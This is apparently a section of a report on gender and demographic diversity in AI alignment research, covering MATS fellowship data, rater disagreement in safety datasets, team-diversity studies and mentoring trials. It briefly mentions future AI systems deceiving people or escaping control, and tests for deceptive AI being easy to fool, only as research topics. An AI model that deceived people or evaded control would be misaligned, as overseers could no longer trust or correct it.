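### How unequal is research talent?

Whether applicants' productivity follows a bell curve or a Pareto law affects the estimate more than almost anything else about them. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of academic research, mentions the common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times more citations than the other 90%. It argues that such differences matter but that people often oversell them.

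If the claim means that a scientist in the top tenth gets five times as many citations as the average scientist outside it, the top tenth receive 36% of all citations. That is less than the 46% implied by an exponent of 1.5, and the loss from a missing tenth would be closer to 6% than 7%. If it means that the top tenth together receive five times as many citations as everyone else combined, output is far more concentrated and the loss would be larger.

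Citations also depend partly on luck. A paper may become famous because it appeared a month before its rivals. If luck explains most of the success of highly cited researchers, the person who takes a missing applicant's place is nearly as likely to become one. Losing the applicant harms the field only if the two differed before the research began, and such differences are surely smaller than the differences in citations.

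Selection is also imperfect. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three cohorts, although MATS summarises this as less than 25%. Explaining 25% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between what selectors see and how fellows perform, which would halve the loss under the bell curve to about 0.02 standard deviations. MATS concluded that ranking people within the top fifth of applicants was largely guesswork. If so, replacing a missing applicant with the next person on the list often makes no difference.

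These correlations cover only people MATS accepted. Applications probably predict performance better across the whole pool, which includes many weak applicants to screen out. Halving the loss may therefore understate how much missing applicants matter.

The number of applicants rose enough between cohorts to allow a crude test, from 878 for cohort 7 to 1,454 for cohort 8. With 100 places in each, a bell curve predicts that the fellows chosen would improve by about 0.2 standard deviations if selection is perfect, or 0.1 if the correlation is 0.5. According to MATS, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across cohorts 6 to 9. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations could easily go unnoticed within that range, and mentors may have raised their expectations as fellows improved. The ratings provide no evidence that a much larger pool greatly improves a cohort, but a scale that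 stops at 10 is also poorly suited to detecting one exceptional person.

### The cost of losing a mentor

One way to measure the effect of losing a mentor is to count the fellowship places lost. A mentor who takes part in every MATS cohort accounts for three or four places a year, but few mentors seem to do that. MATS has had 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years, or about one fellow per mentor per year.

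Not every place produces a researcher. Rocket and colleagues report that in winter 2023–24, mentors thought 41% of scholars could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. At that rate, a mentor with one fellow a year produces a hireable researcher about every two and a half years, and a mentor who takes part in every cohort produces one or two a year.

Losing those places may matter little, because fellowships already produce more graduates than the field can employ. The bigger loss is within employers, where MATS found that supervisors are scarce. None of the published findings gives a typical number of juniors per supervisor, so this estimate assumes three. If an organisation cannot replace a senior researcher who leaves, it loses four jobs, the senior one and three junior ones it can no longer supervise.

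Assume next that the field has 100 people at this level and that 8% are women, as among MATS mentors in winter 2023–24. With an exit ratio of 1.5, the field loses 0.4 extra senior women a year, or two every five years. If each counts as four jobs, that is 1.6 jobs a year. The other 112 women add 5.6 extra exits, so the total rises from 6 to 7.2 jobs a year. The increase is modest because so few senior people are women. If senior women left at twice men's rate, which would fit the wider gap among full professors, the total would be 8.8.

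These totals count a junior's job as lost when she leaves, but an employer can usually fill it from a long queue of fellowship graduates. MATS gave each fellow in summer 2026 a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, as well as housing, meals and travel. If 41% of fellows are hireable, stipends and computing cost about $66,000 per hireable fellow. Replacing six researchers a year would cost about $400,000, which is small compared with the field's total spending. The graduates would still need time to become as good as the women who left.

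No programme can turn a graduate into an experienced supervisor in 12 weeks. If employers refill every junior post, most of the lasting loss comes from the 0.4 senior women lost, and keeping one senior woman would be worth more than keeping several newcomers.

### Which unknown matters most

The exit ratio is the most important unknown in the estimate of extra exits. The table changes one assumption at a time, then combines the most favourable and least favourable values:

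| Assumptions | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 researchers, 20% women, 10% exit rate | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,200 researchers | 2.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 10% women | 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 31% women | 1.9 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| 4% exit rate | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 20% exit rate | 2.4 | 12 | 24 |
| 600 researchers, 10% women, 4% exit rate | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,200 researchers, 31% women, 20% exit rate | 7.4 | 37 | 74 |

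Doubling the size of the field doubles the loss, going from the lowest to the highest exit rate multiplies it by five, and raising the exit ratio from 1.1 to 2 multiplies it by ten. At 1.03, the ratio for scientists who started publishing in 2010, the field would lose one extra woman every three years.

One year of data would not be enough to establish whether more women than usual were leaving the field. With 120 women and a 10% exit rate, about 12 would leave in a typical year, but chance alone would often make it 9 or 15. Nobody could detect one extra exit from these numbers, and even six extra could be chance.

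MATS's alumni survey cannot supply the ratio either. MATS received 123 replies in 2025, warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and publishes no results by gender. The survey's table shows that at least 83% of respondents from every cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary gives 50 to 80% or more.

A better method would be to start from the full list of past fellows and look up where each of them works now, whether or not they reply to emails. MATS could do this from public profiles. Suppose that 20% of its 446 fellows were women, that all of them finished three years ago, and that 27% of the men have since left the field:

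| True exit ratio | Women who would have left | Would the difference stand out from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 32% | Probably not |
| 1.5 | 39% | About an even chance |
| 2 | 49% | Almost certainly |

MATS alone could therefore detect a very large gap but would probably miss one as small as those in other sciences. To detect a smaller gap, several programmes would have to combine their records. If they followed 2,000 people who finish fellowships in 2026, and 30% were women, they would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting a ratio of 1.2 by 2029. They would need to record each person's kind of work as well as their employer, so that a move from safety research to product development counted as leaving. They would also need to ask those who left why they did.

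Potential applicants need a different study, because no list exists of people who never applied. Organisers of large machine-learning conferences could ask a random sample of attendees whether they had considered alignment research, whether they had applied for anything, and what had put them off. The American Economic Association asked its members a similar question about jobs they had avoided. The survey must reach people outside the alignment community, because anyone who stayed away because of the community's reputation is unlikely to be on its mailing lists.

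## Which skills and viewpoints are lost, and does safety research suffer?

Safety research probably suffers a little when women and other underrepresented groups leave or stay away, but nobody appears to have compared the work of mixed and uniform alignment teams. In other fields, mixed teams do slightly better on average. A bigger danger is that a field with a narrow range of people overlooks a whole question and hardly anyone notices.

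### Women's views of alignment

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

These differences rest on the answers of about a dozen women. If half of the men agreed with a statement, the share of women who agreed would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. AE Studio also compared answers to many questions, so a few differences would have appeared by chance. AE Studio itself works on neglected approaches to alignment, which gives it a reason to welcome signs that new people would bring new approaches.

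Female applicants to MATS were more interested than male applicants in governance and less interested in interpretability. They were also more interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with people and with each other. MATS noted that this seemed to match the survey's result on coexistence, although someone can find cooperative AI interesting without objecting to control.

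Even if women and men in the field do hold different views, recruiting more women would barely change the field's average opinion. If the two groups differ by half a point on a five-point scale, for example, raising women's share from 10% to 30% would move the average by a tenth of a point. New people matter more if a few of them start projects that nobody else would have started, but opinion surveys don't measure how often that happens.

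### Raters who judge whether an answer is safe

The evidence is much better for raters, the people AI developers pay to judge a model's answers. Developers use these judgments to train and test models. In a typical project, three to five raters judge each answer, and the developer goes with the majority.

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters' majority verdict differed from that of the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the raters had called it safe, so a more varied panel is not necessarily more cautious.

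In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found no clear effect of race or gender alone on raters' judgments of 1,340 chatbot conversations, but combinations of the two mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. A team that hired one woman to represent women's views could therefore get quite different judgments depending on whom it hired. Some individual conversations did divide raters by race. In one, which the researchers chose to illustrate disagreement, a user proposed going to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

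Raters differ in similar ways when they judge images. In *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), 637 people of different ages, sexes and ethnicities judged 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. The table gives the probability that a person from the first group would give a higher harm score than a person from the second, where 0.5 means no difference.

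| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm as others would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps were smaller when people guessed how others would react, which suggests people can partly foresee objections they do not share. The researchers chose the images because trained raters had disagreed about them, so the gaps would probably be smaller for ordinary images.

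Women seem to give higher scores because they judge harm slightly differently in general, not mainly because so many of the sexual images showed women. *Just a strange pic* (2025) tested this on images from the same collection by removing 350 that were sexual or related to gender, and the gap between women and men stayed almost the same.

The existing safety checks, two automatic filters and a group of trained raters, often passed images that the varied panel considered harmful, especially images involving bias. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels drawn from one ethnic group. Of the 450 bias-related images, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would have passed. That is about 6% of the images, enough to matter to a company that serves millions of people.

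### How much a person's group predicts

A rater's demographic group is a very weak predictor of that rater's judgments. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from Aroyo and colleagues' dataset and two others. No single characteristic, such as gender or age, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same item, or more than 1.7% in the chatbot conversations. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found that these characteristics had little influence on predictions of how an individual would judge a text.

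Groups still differ, and the differences become visible in averages. Wang and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the rater's group tends to differ from that, and the rater's personal taste. Averaging many ratings from one group cancels out the personal tastes, but the group's tendency remains. Suppose women call a certain answer unsafe 5 percentage points more often than men. This gap would not be visible in the ratings of one woman or even ten, but it probably would be in the averages of 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

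Adding one woman to a team of five men is therefore an unreliable way to find out what women think of a model's answers, and a survey would work better. She may improve the team's research for other reasons, such as knowing a method the others don't.

Raters also disagree for reasons other than their values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, worked out simple rules that reproduced each rater's judgments of the 350 conversations. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot had replied safely. Others disagreed about a point the instructions left open, such as whether changing the subject was an adequate reply.

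Some differences between groups looked more like differences in values than misunderstandings. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most of the groups would have flagged some conversations that a majority vote passed as safe. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstandings, but someone would still have to decide whose standard the model should follow.

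### How feedback changes a model

The choice of raters affects which model people get. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score their replies. They then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 American men was usually worse for everyone else than one chosen by 100 representative Americans. Larger representative groups chose better than smaller ones, but no model satisfied everyone. When Americans compared four models, at most 45% would have ranked the most popular one first.

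In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They found that models trained on different social groups' preferences behaved differently.

Politics can have the same effect. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback. One copy learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The two copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. Real audiences are less divided, and some of the differences would have appeared by chance in training. But in every run, the answers moved on average towards the party that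 had supplied most of the feedback.

Pooling the feedback removed most of the effect. In a test with a smaller model, two copies that learned from separate audiences gave different answers to 32% of the questions. When both copies learned from the whole population, they differed on 4%.

A company can therefore broaden a narrow set of raters without changing its staff. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50, or about $14,000 for the 637 people whose answers they used, so an all-male team can easily afford to ask women for their views. How much those views count still depends on the staff, who decide whether to ask, which questions to ask, and what to do when the answers conflict.

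### Do mixed teams do better research?

Scientists from underrepresented groups seem to produce more new ideas. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) analysed the dissertations of about 1.2 million people who earned US doctorates between 1977 and 2015, counting an idea as new when a dissertation linked two concepts for the first time. Students whose sex or race was underrepresented in their field made such links more often, but other scholars took them up less often. These students were also less likely to have successful academic careers, even when their ideas were as influential as others'.

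Work that links two distant subjects may get little response because nobody can use the result, rather than because of who wrote it. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that recruiting new people is enough. If colleagues overlook the recruits' best ideas, the field gets only part of the benefit of training them.

The strongest evidence on teams comes from medicine. *Gender-Diverse Teams Produce More Novel and Higher-Impact Scientific Ideas* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) examined 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Papers by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more highly cited than papers by same-gender teams of the same size. The advantage was larger for more balanced teams, and it remained after the researchers accounted for differences between individual scientists.

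Something else may still have caused the difference. A well-run laboratory may attract both women and good projects, for example. Citations also measure attention, and an alignment method can be popular without being safe.

If the result does apply to alignment, women's share of the field would affect many teams. If teams of five formed at random and 10% of researchers were women, about 59% of teams would be all male. If 31% were women, as among MATS applicants in summer 2026, about 16% would be.

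Research on teams in general finds a weaker link between diversity and performance. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 615 reports. Diversity in demographics, job background and ways of thinking each correlated with better performance, but the average correlations were below 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, a guess that the more diverse of two teams performed better would be right about 53% of the time. The correlations were somewhat higher for complex tasks and creative work, and alignment research is both complex and creative.

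An average effect near zero can include large positive and negative effects that cancel out. A psychologist may save one team from a badly designed experiment, while another team spends months learning to understand its psychologist. The average is still the best guide for a manager who knows nothing else about a team, and it does not justify promising large benefits.

### The Hong–Page theorem

People who believe that variety matters more than ability often cite a theorem from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. In their model, people search for the best solution to a problem, each with their own method, and when one gets stuck, the next continues from there. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a group chosen at random will beat a group of the best individuals.

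The idea behind the proof is simple. The best individuals may use nearly the same method and get stuck in the same places. Suppose that a team already has a researcher who can solve 80 of 100 problems and wants to add a second:

| Second researcher | Solves alone | Of these, new to the team | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good, with the same method | 79 | 2 | 82 |
| Weaker, with a different method | 50 | 15 | 95 |
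| Weaker, with the same method | 50 | 0 | 80 |

The weaker researcher with a different method adds the most. But the third row shows that someone who adds no new method doesn't help, whatever their sex or race. A woman who learned machine learning from the same courses as her male colleagues may well use the same methods, while a man who trained in neuroscience may use different ones.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the assumptions of Hong and Page's theorem almost contain its conclusion. Hong and Page assume that for every imperfect solution, somebody in the population can improve it. They also assume a pool of candidates so large that it holds many copies of each person, which no real employer has. The "best" group then consists entirely of copies of the single best person, who sometimes gets stuck, while a large random group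 includes everyone needed to reach the best solution.

Thompson's criticism applies when the theorem is used to prove a general rule, but the example in the table does not depend on clones. Researchers who make the same mistakes are a problem in safety work because one team often checks another's results, and the second check adds little if both teams would miss the same flaw.

The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution as soon as they see it, which fits alignment poorly. Alignment researchers often disagree about what counts as progress, and some respondents to AE Studio's survey worried that the field had no objective measure of whether research had made a difference. If nobody can tell that an unfamiliar idea is better, a varied group may simply argue. The dissertation study suggests that people from underrepresented groups would then lose more of those arguments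 than they should.

### Other disciplines and mid-career professionals

More than 55% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey thought the field should be more multidisciplinary. In their written answers, several called for more work with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists, and others mentioned game theory and neuroscience. Many current alignment problems resemble ones that those disciplines study. A psychologist who has spent years designing experiments in which people can lie might see at once why a test for deceptive AI is easy to fool.

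Experienced professionals can find it hard to get into AI safety. In one series of interviews, 18 of them described trying to enter the field, and 7 leaders and recruiters described hiring. The professionals had about 15 years' experience on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and health care. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine candidates didn't know which signals employers were looking for.

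Some of those signals had little to do with skill. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, for example by asking which events candidates had attended or checking whether they knew its vocabulary. Someone who has worked for the same hospital for 20 years would do badly on these questions even if they cared a great deal about AI risk. Several people told a public-health specialist who had spent most of a long career in government that former officials were too rigid for the field. The specialist replied that public-health workers constantly have to deal with new problems using poor information.

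Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep trying. That is a high proportion, but most of the interviewees had volunteered after reading an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so frustrated people were more likely to come forward. Many also wanted jobs in operations, communications or policy, so the interviews are weaker evidence about, for example, a physicist who applies to do technical research.

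Employers also had reasons to be cautious. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Another found that people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in trial work, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. A long career elsewhere does not guarantee that someone can do a new job, but a trial, unlike a question about conferences, at least measures their performance.

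Some talented people, such as capable organisers, may also never apply because they mistakenly believe the field values only brilliance. In AE Studio's surveys, alignment researchers overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence, and effective altruists did so even more. Effective altruists also underestimated how much others valued hard work and the ability to collaborate.

### AI ethics and AI safety

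Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor treatment of workers. Alignment researchers more often study how future systems might deceive people or escape their control. The two groups share many methods and both want AI to behave better, but they seldom work together.

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 machine-learning and language-processing conferences. More than 80% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, compared with the half expected if the fields were the same size and people chose collaborators at random. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields, so the connection depends on a small number of people. If a few of them left, the two fields could lose almost all contact.

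Part of this distance is ordinary specialisation, just as heart surgeons publish mostly with other heart surgeons. Another part is disagreement about what matters. Some ethics researchers think that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. They would turn down a job in alignment, so they have not been excluded in the way that a rejected applicant has.

The field's culture may keep out people who would like to join. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that effective altruism and related movements shaped a community that produces its own knowledge and recruits its own members. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and concluded that these reinforce one another. For example, a student might learn about AI risk on a forum, get career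 advice from people who read the same forum, and win a prize from judges who share its assumptions.

That account explains how a narrow set of views could persist, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Many new fields begin with a small group of people who know each other. But some insiders have similar concerns. AE Studio used a language model to summarise its respondents' written answers, and the summary described a small, insular community in which a few leading thinkers had too much influence.

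Working separately makes research harder for both alignment and ethics researchers. Alignment researchers who want models to follow human values need to know whose values they mean, and ethics researchers have studied that question for years. Ethics researchers who want to check whether a model discriminates could use interpretability tools to look inside it. Joint projects might save both groups a lot of work, though nobody has measured how much.

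### Politics and unspoken disagreement

Conservatives are very rare among alignment researchers, judging by AE Studio's survey. This probably matters little for making neural networks easier to interpret, but it matters more for deciding how a model should discuss abortion or which government powers a safety law should create. The value respondents placed on individual liberty was the best predictor of whether they supported a pause or dramatic slowdown in AI development, so moral outlook seems to influence researchers' views on strategy.

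A field with few conservatives might fail to anticipate an objection that half a legislature will raise. As with raters, it can partly make up for this by asking people outside the field. The survey cannot show why there were so few conservatives, which may have more to do with who studies computer science and who reads the forums than with any hostility.

Alignment researchers also misjudge what their colleagues believe. They expected the community to see work on making AI safer as incompatible with work on making it more capable, but most respondents disagreed. People who think their opinion is unpopular may therefore have more support than they realize. If they keep quiet, the field loses their views even though nobody has left.

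### Missing skills and missing questions

A team usually notices when it lacks a skill. If it can't analyse its survey data, it knows that it needs a statistician and can advertise for one or pay a consultant, though the search may take months and the team may choose badly.

When nobody asks a research question, its absence is hard to notice. If three raters judge an answer and the majority wins, the third rater's view looks like a mistake, and the final data don't show that an entire group might have agreed with it. Aroyo and colleagues could study the disagreement only because they collected over 100 ratings of each conversation and recorded who gave them. Likewise, probably nobody decided to leave Black communities out of the safety papers in the earlier study of race, but none of those papers named them.

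The conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected suggest that most questions occur to all sorts of people, though more often to some than to others. Participants could choose their own topics. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked about elections more often than younger people. However, when the researchers grouped very similar opening messages, 84% of the groups came from people at least as varied as would be expected by chance.

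This makes it less likely that losing part of one group removes a question completely. Suppose that a field has 480 men and either 120 or 60 women, as it might in the long run if women left at the normal rate or at twice that rate. The table shows the chance that nobody in the field thinks of a particular question:

| Who would think of the question | With 120 women | With 60 women |
|---|---|---|
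| 1 in 100 women and 1 in 200 men | 3% | 5% |
| 1 in 50 women and no men | 9% | 30% |

Losing half of the women more than triples the risk that nobody raises a question that occurs only to women, but it makes little difference for questions that occur to both sexes. Questions that occur only to women are probably rare in technical research, but they may be more common in work on how people use AI, such as studies of chatbots that flatter or pressure a user in a relationship.

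MATS fellows work on their mentors' topics, so a fellow with an unusual question needs a mentor who sees the point of it. If almost all mentors come from the same background, the question can go unstudied even though someone in the field has thought of it.

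## Which measures bring people in and keep them?

Mentoring has the best evidence for keeping women in research careers. In a randomised trial, a two-day workshop with senior women made women economists about 11 percentage points more likely to hold tenured or tenure-track jobs. Short exercises that address worries about belonging have helped some groups of students a little and others not at all. At one research funder, hiding applicants' names and universities reduced the advantage of famous universities but did not change women's chances.

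Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of these measures in alignment research. The table lists studies from other fields, starting with the strongest evidence about research careers.

| Measure | Design | People | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop with senior women economists | Randomised | 365 women | 4 to 14 years |
| Peer mentors for engineering students | Randomised | 150 women | Until a year after graduation |
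| Belonging exercise at 22 US colleges | Randomised | 26,911 students | One year |
| Campaign in university classrooms | Randomised | 1,799 students | Several years |
| Belonging exercise at a technology company | Close to random | 506 new engineers | One year |
| Blinded first stage of a research award | Before and after | 2,291 applications | Seven years of awards |

### Mentoring for women economists

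The American Economic Association's committee on the status of women runs a workshop called CeMENT for junior women at research universities. Each group has four or five participants with similar research interests and one or two senior women. Each participant gets about an hour of comments on a paper or grant proposal, and panels of mentors discuss publishing, tenure and life outside work.

More women applied than the workshop could take, so the organisers chose participants by lottery. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) compared 202 women who won a place with 163 who did not, in six cohorts from 2004 to 2014. They looked up what all 365 women were doing in 2018.

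| Outcome in 2018 | Average for the whole sample | Effect of the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0% | +11.0 points |
| Tenure at a top-50 university | 12.6% | +9.3 points |
| Tenure at a university outside the top 200 | 18.6% | −12.0 points |
| Tenure at any university | 55.1% | −5.3 points |
| Job outside academia | 23.3% | −9.5 points |

The workshop kept more women in academia and helped some get tenure at higher-ranked universities. It did not raise the total number with tenure, because gains at highly ranked universities and losses at unranked ones roughly cancelled out. The fall of 5.3 points could easily be due to chance.

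The 11-point gain is also uncertain, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 22 points. Twenty-eight of the women who lost the draw reapplied and attended later, which would have hidden part of the benefit in a simple comparison. Ginther and colleagues corrected for this by using the result of the original draw.

Participants published 1.6 more papers before tenure than they otherwise would have. That explains only part of their success, since about two-thirds of the effect on tenure at top-50 universities remained after the researchers adjusted for publications and grants. Ginther and Na found in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* that participants also gained three more coauthors before tenure. Contacts might help even more in alignment research, where employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust.

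The comparison with alignment has limits. These women already had research jobs and wanted mentoring enough to apply for it. The trial also measured retention in academia, not in economics as a whole.

Alignment research also has few senior women to act as mentors. If 8 of 100 senior researchers are women, and each mentors a group of four or five, one workshop could serve 32 to 40 junior women. Mentoring would take the senior women away from their own research, so organisers should pay them for it or reduce their other duties.

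### Peer mentors in engineering

Mentors don't have to be senior. In *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences* (Dennehy and Dasgupta, 2017), they were older engineering students, who received $100 for each student they mentored. The researchers recruited 150 women starting engineering degrees at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and randomly gave 52 a female mentor, 51 a male mentor and 47 no mentor. The new students did not know the study was about mentoring. Pairs met about once a month during the first year.

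Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta (2022), in *Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts*, followed the same women until a year after graduation.

| Outcome | Female mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in engineering after one year | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| Had an engineering internship | 82% | 65% | 61% |
| Graduated in engineering | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Graduated in any STEM subject | 92% | 78% | 81% |

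The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's review service, gave the trial its top rating for design in *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences* (2021). But the trial was small. The differences in engineering degrees could be due to chance. So could the difference in STEM degrees between women with a female mentor and those with none, which was about six women. The difference in STEM degrees between women with female mentors and those with male mentors was only just statistically significant, as was the difference Wu and colleagues found between women with female mentors and all the others.

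Some of the women with female mentors left engineering for computer science, mathematics or another science. A mentoring programme in alignment could similarly keep women in AI research without keeping them in alignment.

Women with female mentors kept their confidence in their engineering ability, while the other women's confidence fell. Having a female mentor did not improve their grades. Students found male mentors just as supportive but felt somewhat closer to female ones. Dennehy and Dasgupta expected the mentor's sex to matter less after the first year of college, so male mentors might work as well for established researchers. This trial could not test that.

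### Exercises about belonging

Many new students feel lonely or struggle with the work. A student who sees few people like herself may take these difficulties as a sign that she doesn't belong, and stop looking for friends or asking for help. Belonging exercises are meant to prevent this by showing students that such worries are common and usually fade. In a typical exercise, students read older students' accounts of overcoming the same worries, then write advice for future students.

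In *Two brief interventions to mitigate a “chilly climate” transform women’s experience* (2015), the psychologist Gregory Walton and colleagues tested two short exercises, one of them about belonging, on new engineering students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. According to the University of Waterloo's *Small changes produce dramatic results for women in engineering* (2014), women who attended a brief session had grades 10 per cent higher than those who did not.

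In programmes where fewer than 20% of students were women, women averaged about 65% and men 75%, according to a longer account by the University of Waterloo. If the 65% was the average for women who had no session, the exercises closed the gap if they raised women's grades by ten percentage points, or about two-thirds of it if they raised them by a tenth, which is 6.5 points. Either would be a large effect for a brief session, but better grades do not show that more women stayed in engineering.

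A much larger trial found a smaller benefit. In *Where and With Whom Does a Brief Social-Belonging Intervention Promote Progress* (2023), students at 22 institutions spent less than 30 minutes on an online exercise before they started college. Stanford News' *Improving student success through social belonging* (2023) reports that, among groups that had been less likely to complete the first year full-time, the share who did so rose by two percentage points if their college was supportive. The researchers estimated that about 12,000 more students a year would complete the first year if every similar American college used the exercise. These colleges admit more than a million students a year, so the exercise would help about one in 100.

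The exercise did not seem to help groups that had little chance to feel at home. *Who Gets to Belong in College?* (Kroeper, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) divided students into 374 groups by college, year of entry, race and whether they were the first generation of their family to attend college. For each group, it measured how strongly the students who had not done the exercise felt they belonged at the end of their first year. In roughly the lowest third of groups on this measure, the exercise had no detectable effect on how many students completed the year.

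Only 28% of the Black groups and 22% of the Asian groups were above this threshold, compared with 97% of the white groups. The exercise was therefore least likely to work for some of the students with the most reason to doubt that they belonged. Every college had at least one group below the threshold.

Students felt more at home where their group made up a larger share of the college and where they had made close friends. Having a helpful mentor on the staff was only weakly associated with belonging, and the association nearly disappeared after Kroeper and colleagues adjusted for the group's share of the college. This is only a correlation between groups, and a mentor could help someone's career without making a whole group feel welcome, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the mentoring trials.

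The researchers did not define the groups by sex, so these results don't show when the exercise would help women in a mostly male field. ECR Hub's *A Belonging Intervention to Improve STEM Outcomes for Women and Underrepresented Students* describes a related project that would be a closer guide, with more than 40,000 students in STEM courses at 22 colleges.

An exercise can also fail because there is no problem for it to solve. Hammarlund (2022) found no effect in an introductory biology course where groups already performed about equally well, though the exercise did raise scores in classes whose instructors thought intelligence was fixed. Students may find such classes more threatening. These findings are compatible with those from the 22 colleges. The exercise may help most where people have reason to worry about belonging but can still find friends and support.

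*A Brief Social-Belonging Intervention in the Workplace* describes the test in the setting most like an AI company. The participants were newly hired engineers at a technology firm on the US West Coast, 24% of them women. Women received smaller bonuses relative to their salaries than men did, and the social-belonging exercise had no statistically significant effect on bonuses. The study included only about 120 women, so it could have missed a small benefit, and bonuses are a poor measure of who will stay.

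Campbell (2024) tested a social marketing campaign, which promotes beneficial behaviour much as advertisers promote products. Students from underrepresented racial groups who encountered the campaign early in college had better grades several years later. In a survey after three months, students from marginalised groups also reported a stronger sense of belonging and better health. As with the Waterloo trial, better grades are encouraging but do not show that people stayed in a field.

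An alignment fellowship could add a belonging exercise to its first day at almost no cost. But if fellows have good reason to feel unwelcome, telling them their worries will fade would be misleading and ineffective.

### Hiding names and universities

The Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation gives about ten awards a year to young American professors in chemistry and the life sciences. Starting with the 2021 awards, it told applicants to leave their name, sex and university out of their first proposal. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks) compares the four years before the change with the first four after it.

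Before the change, the 25 most prestigious universities received 75% of the awards on average, or roughly 28 out of 38. In the next three years they received 45%, or about 14 out of 32. Applicants from the top ten universities had been 1.6 times as likely as the average applicant to pass the first stage, and this fell to 1.2 times.

Women passed the first stage and won awards at about the same rate as men both before and after the change, so there was no bias for blinding to remove. Hultgren and colleagues also cite studies with mixed results. Some found that blinding reduced bias against women, others found no effect, and one found less bias when reviewers knew who the applicants were. MATS's partly blinded review did not clearly change women's chances either.

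Other changes could explain part of the result, because this was not a randomised trial. The foundation received about a third fewer applications after the change, partly because of the pandemic, and it used different reviewers each year. It also told reviewers it wanted to study prestige bias, which may have made them more generous to applicants who seemed to come from less wealthy universities. Still, the shift was large and lasted through later stages in which reviewers could see applicants' names and universities.

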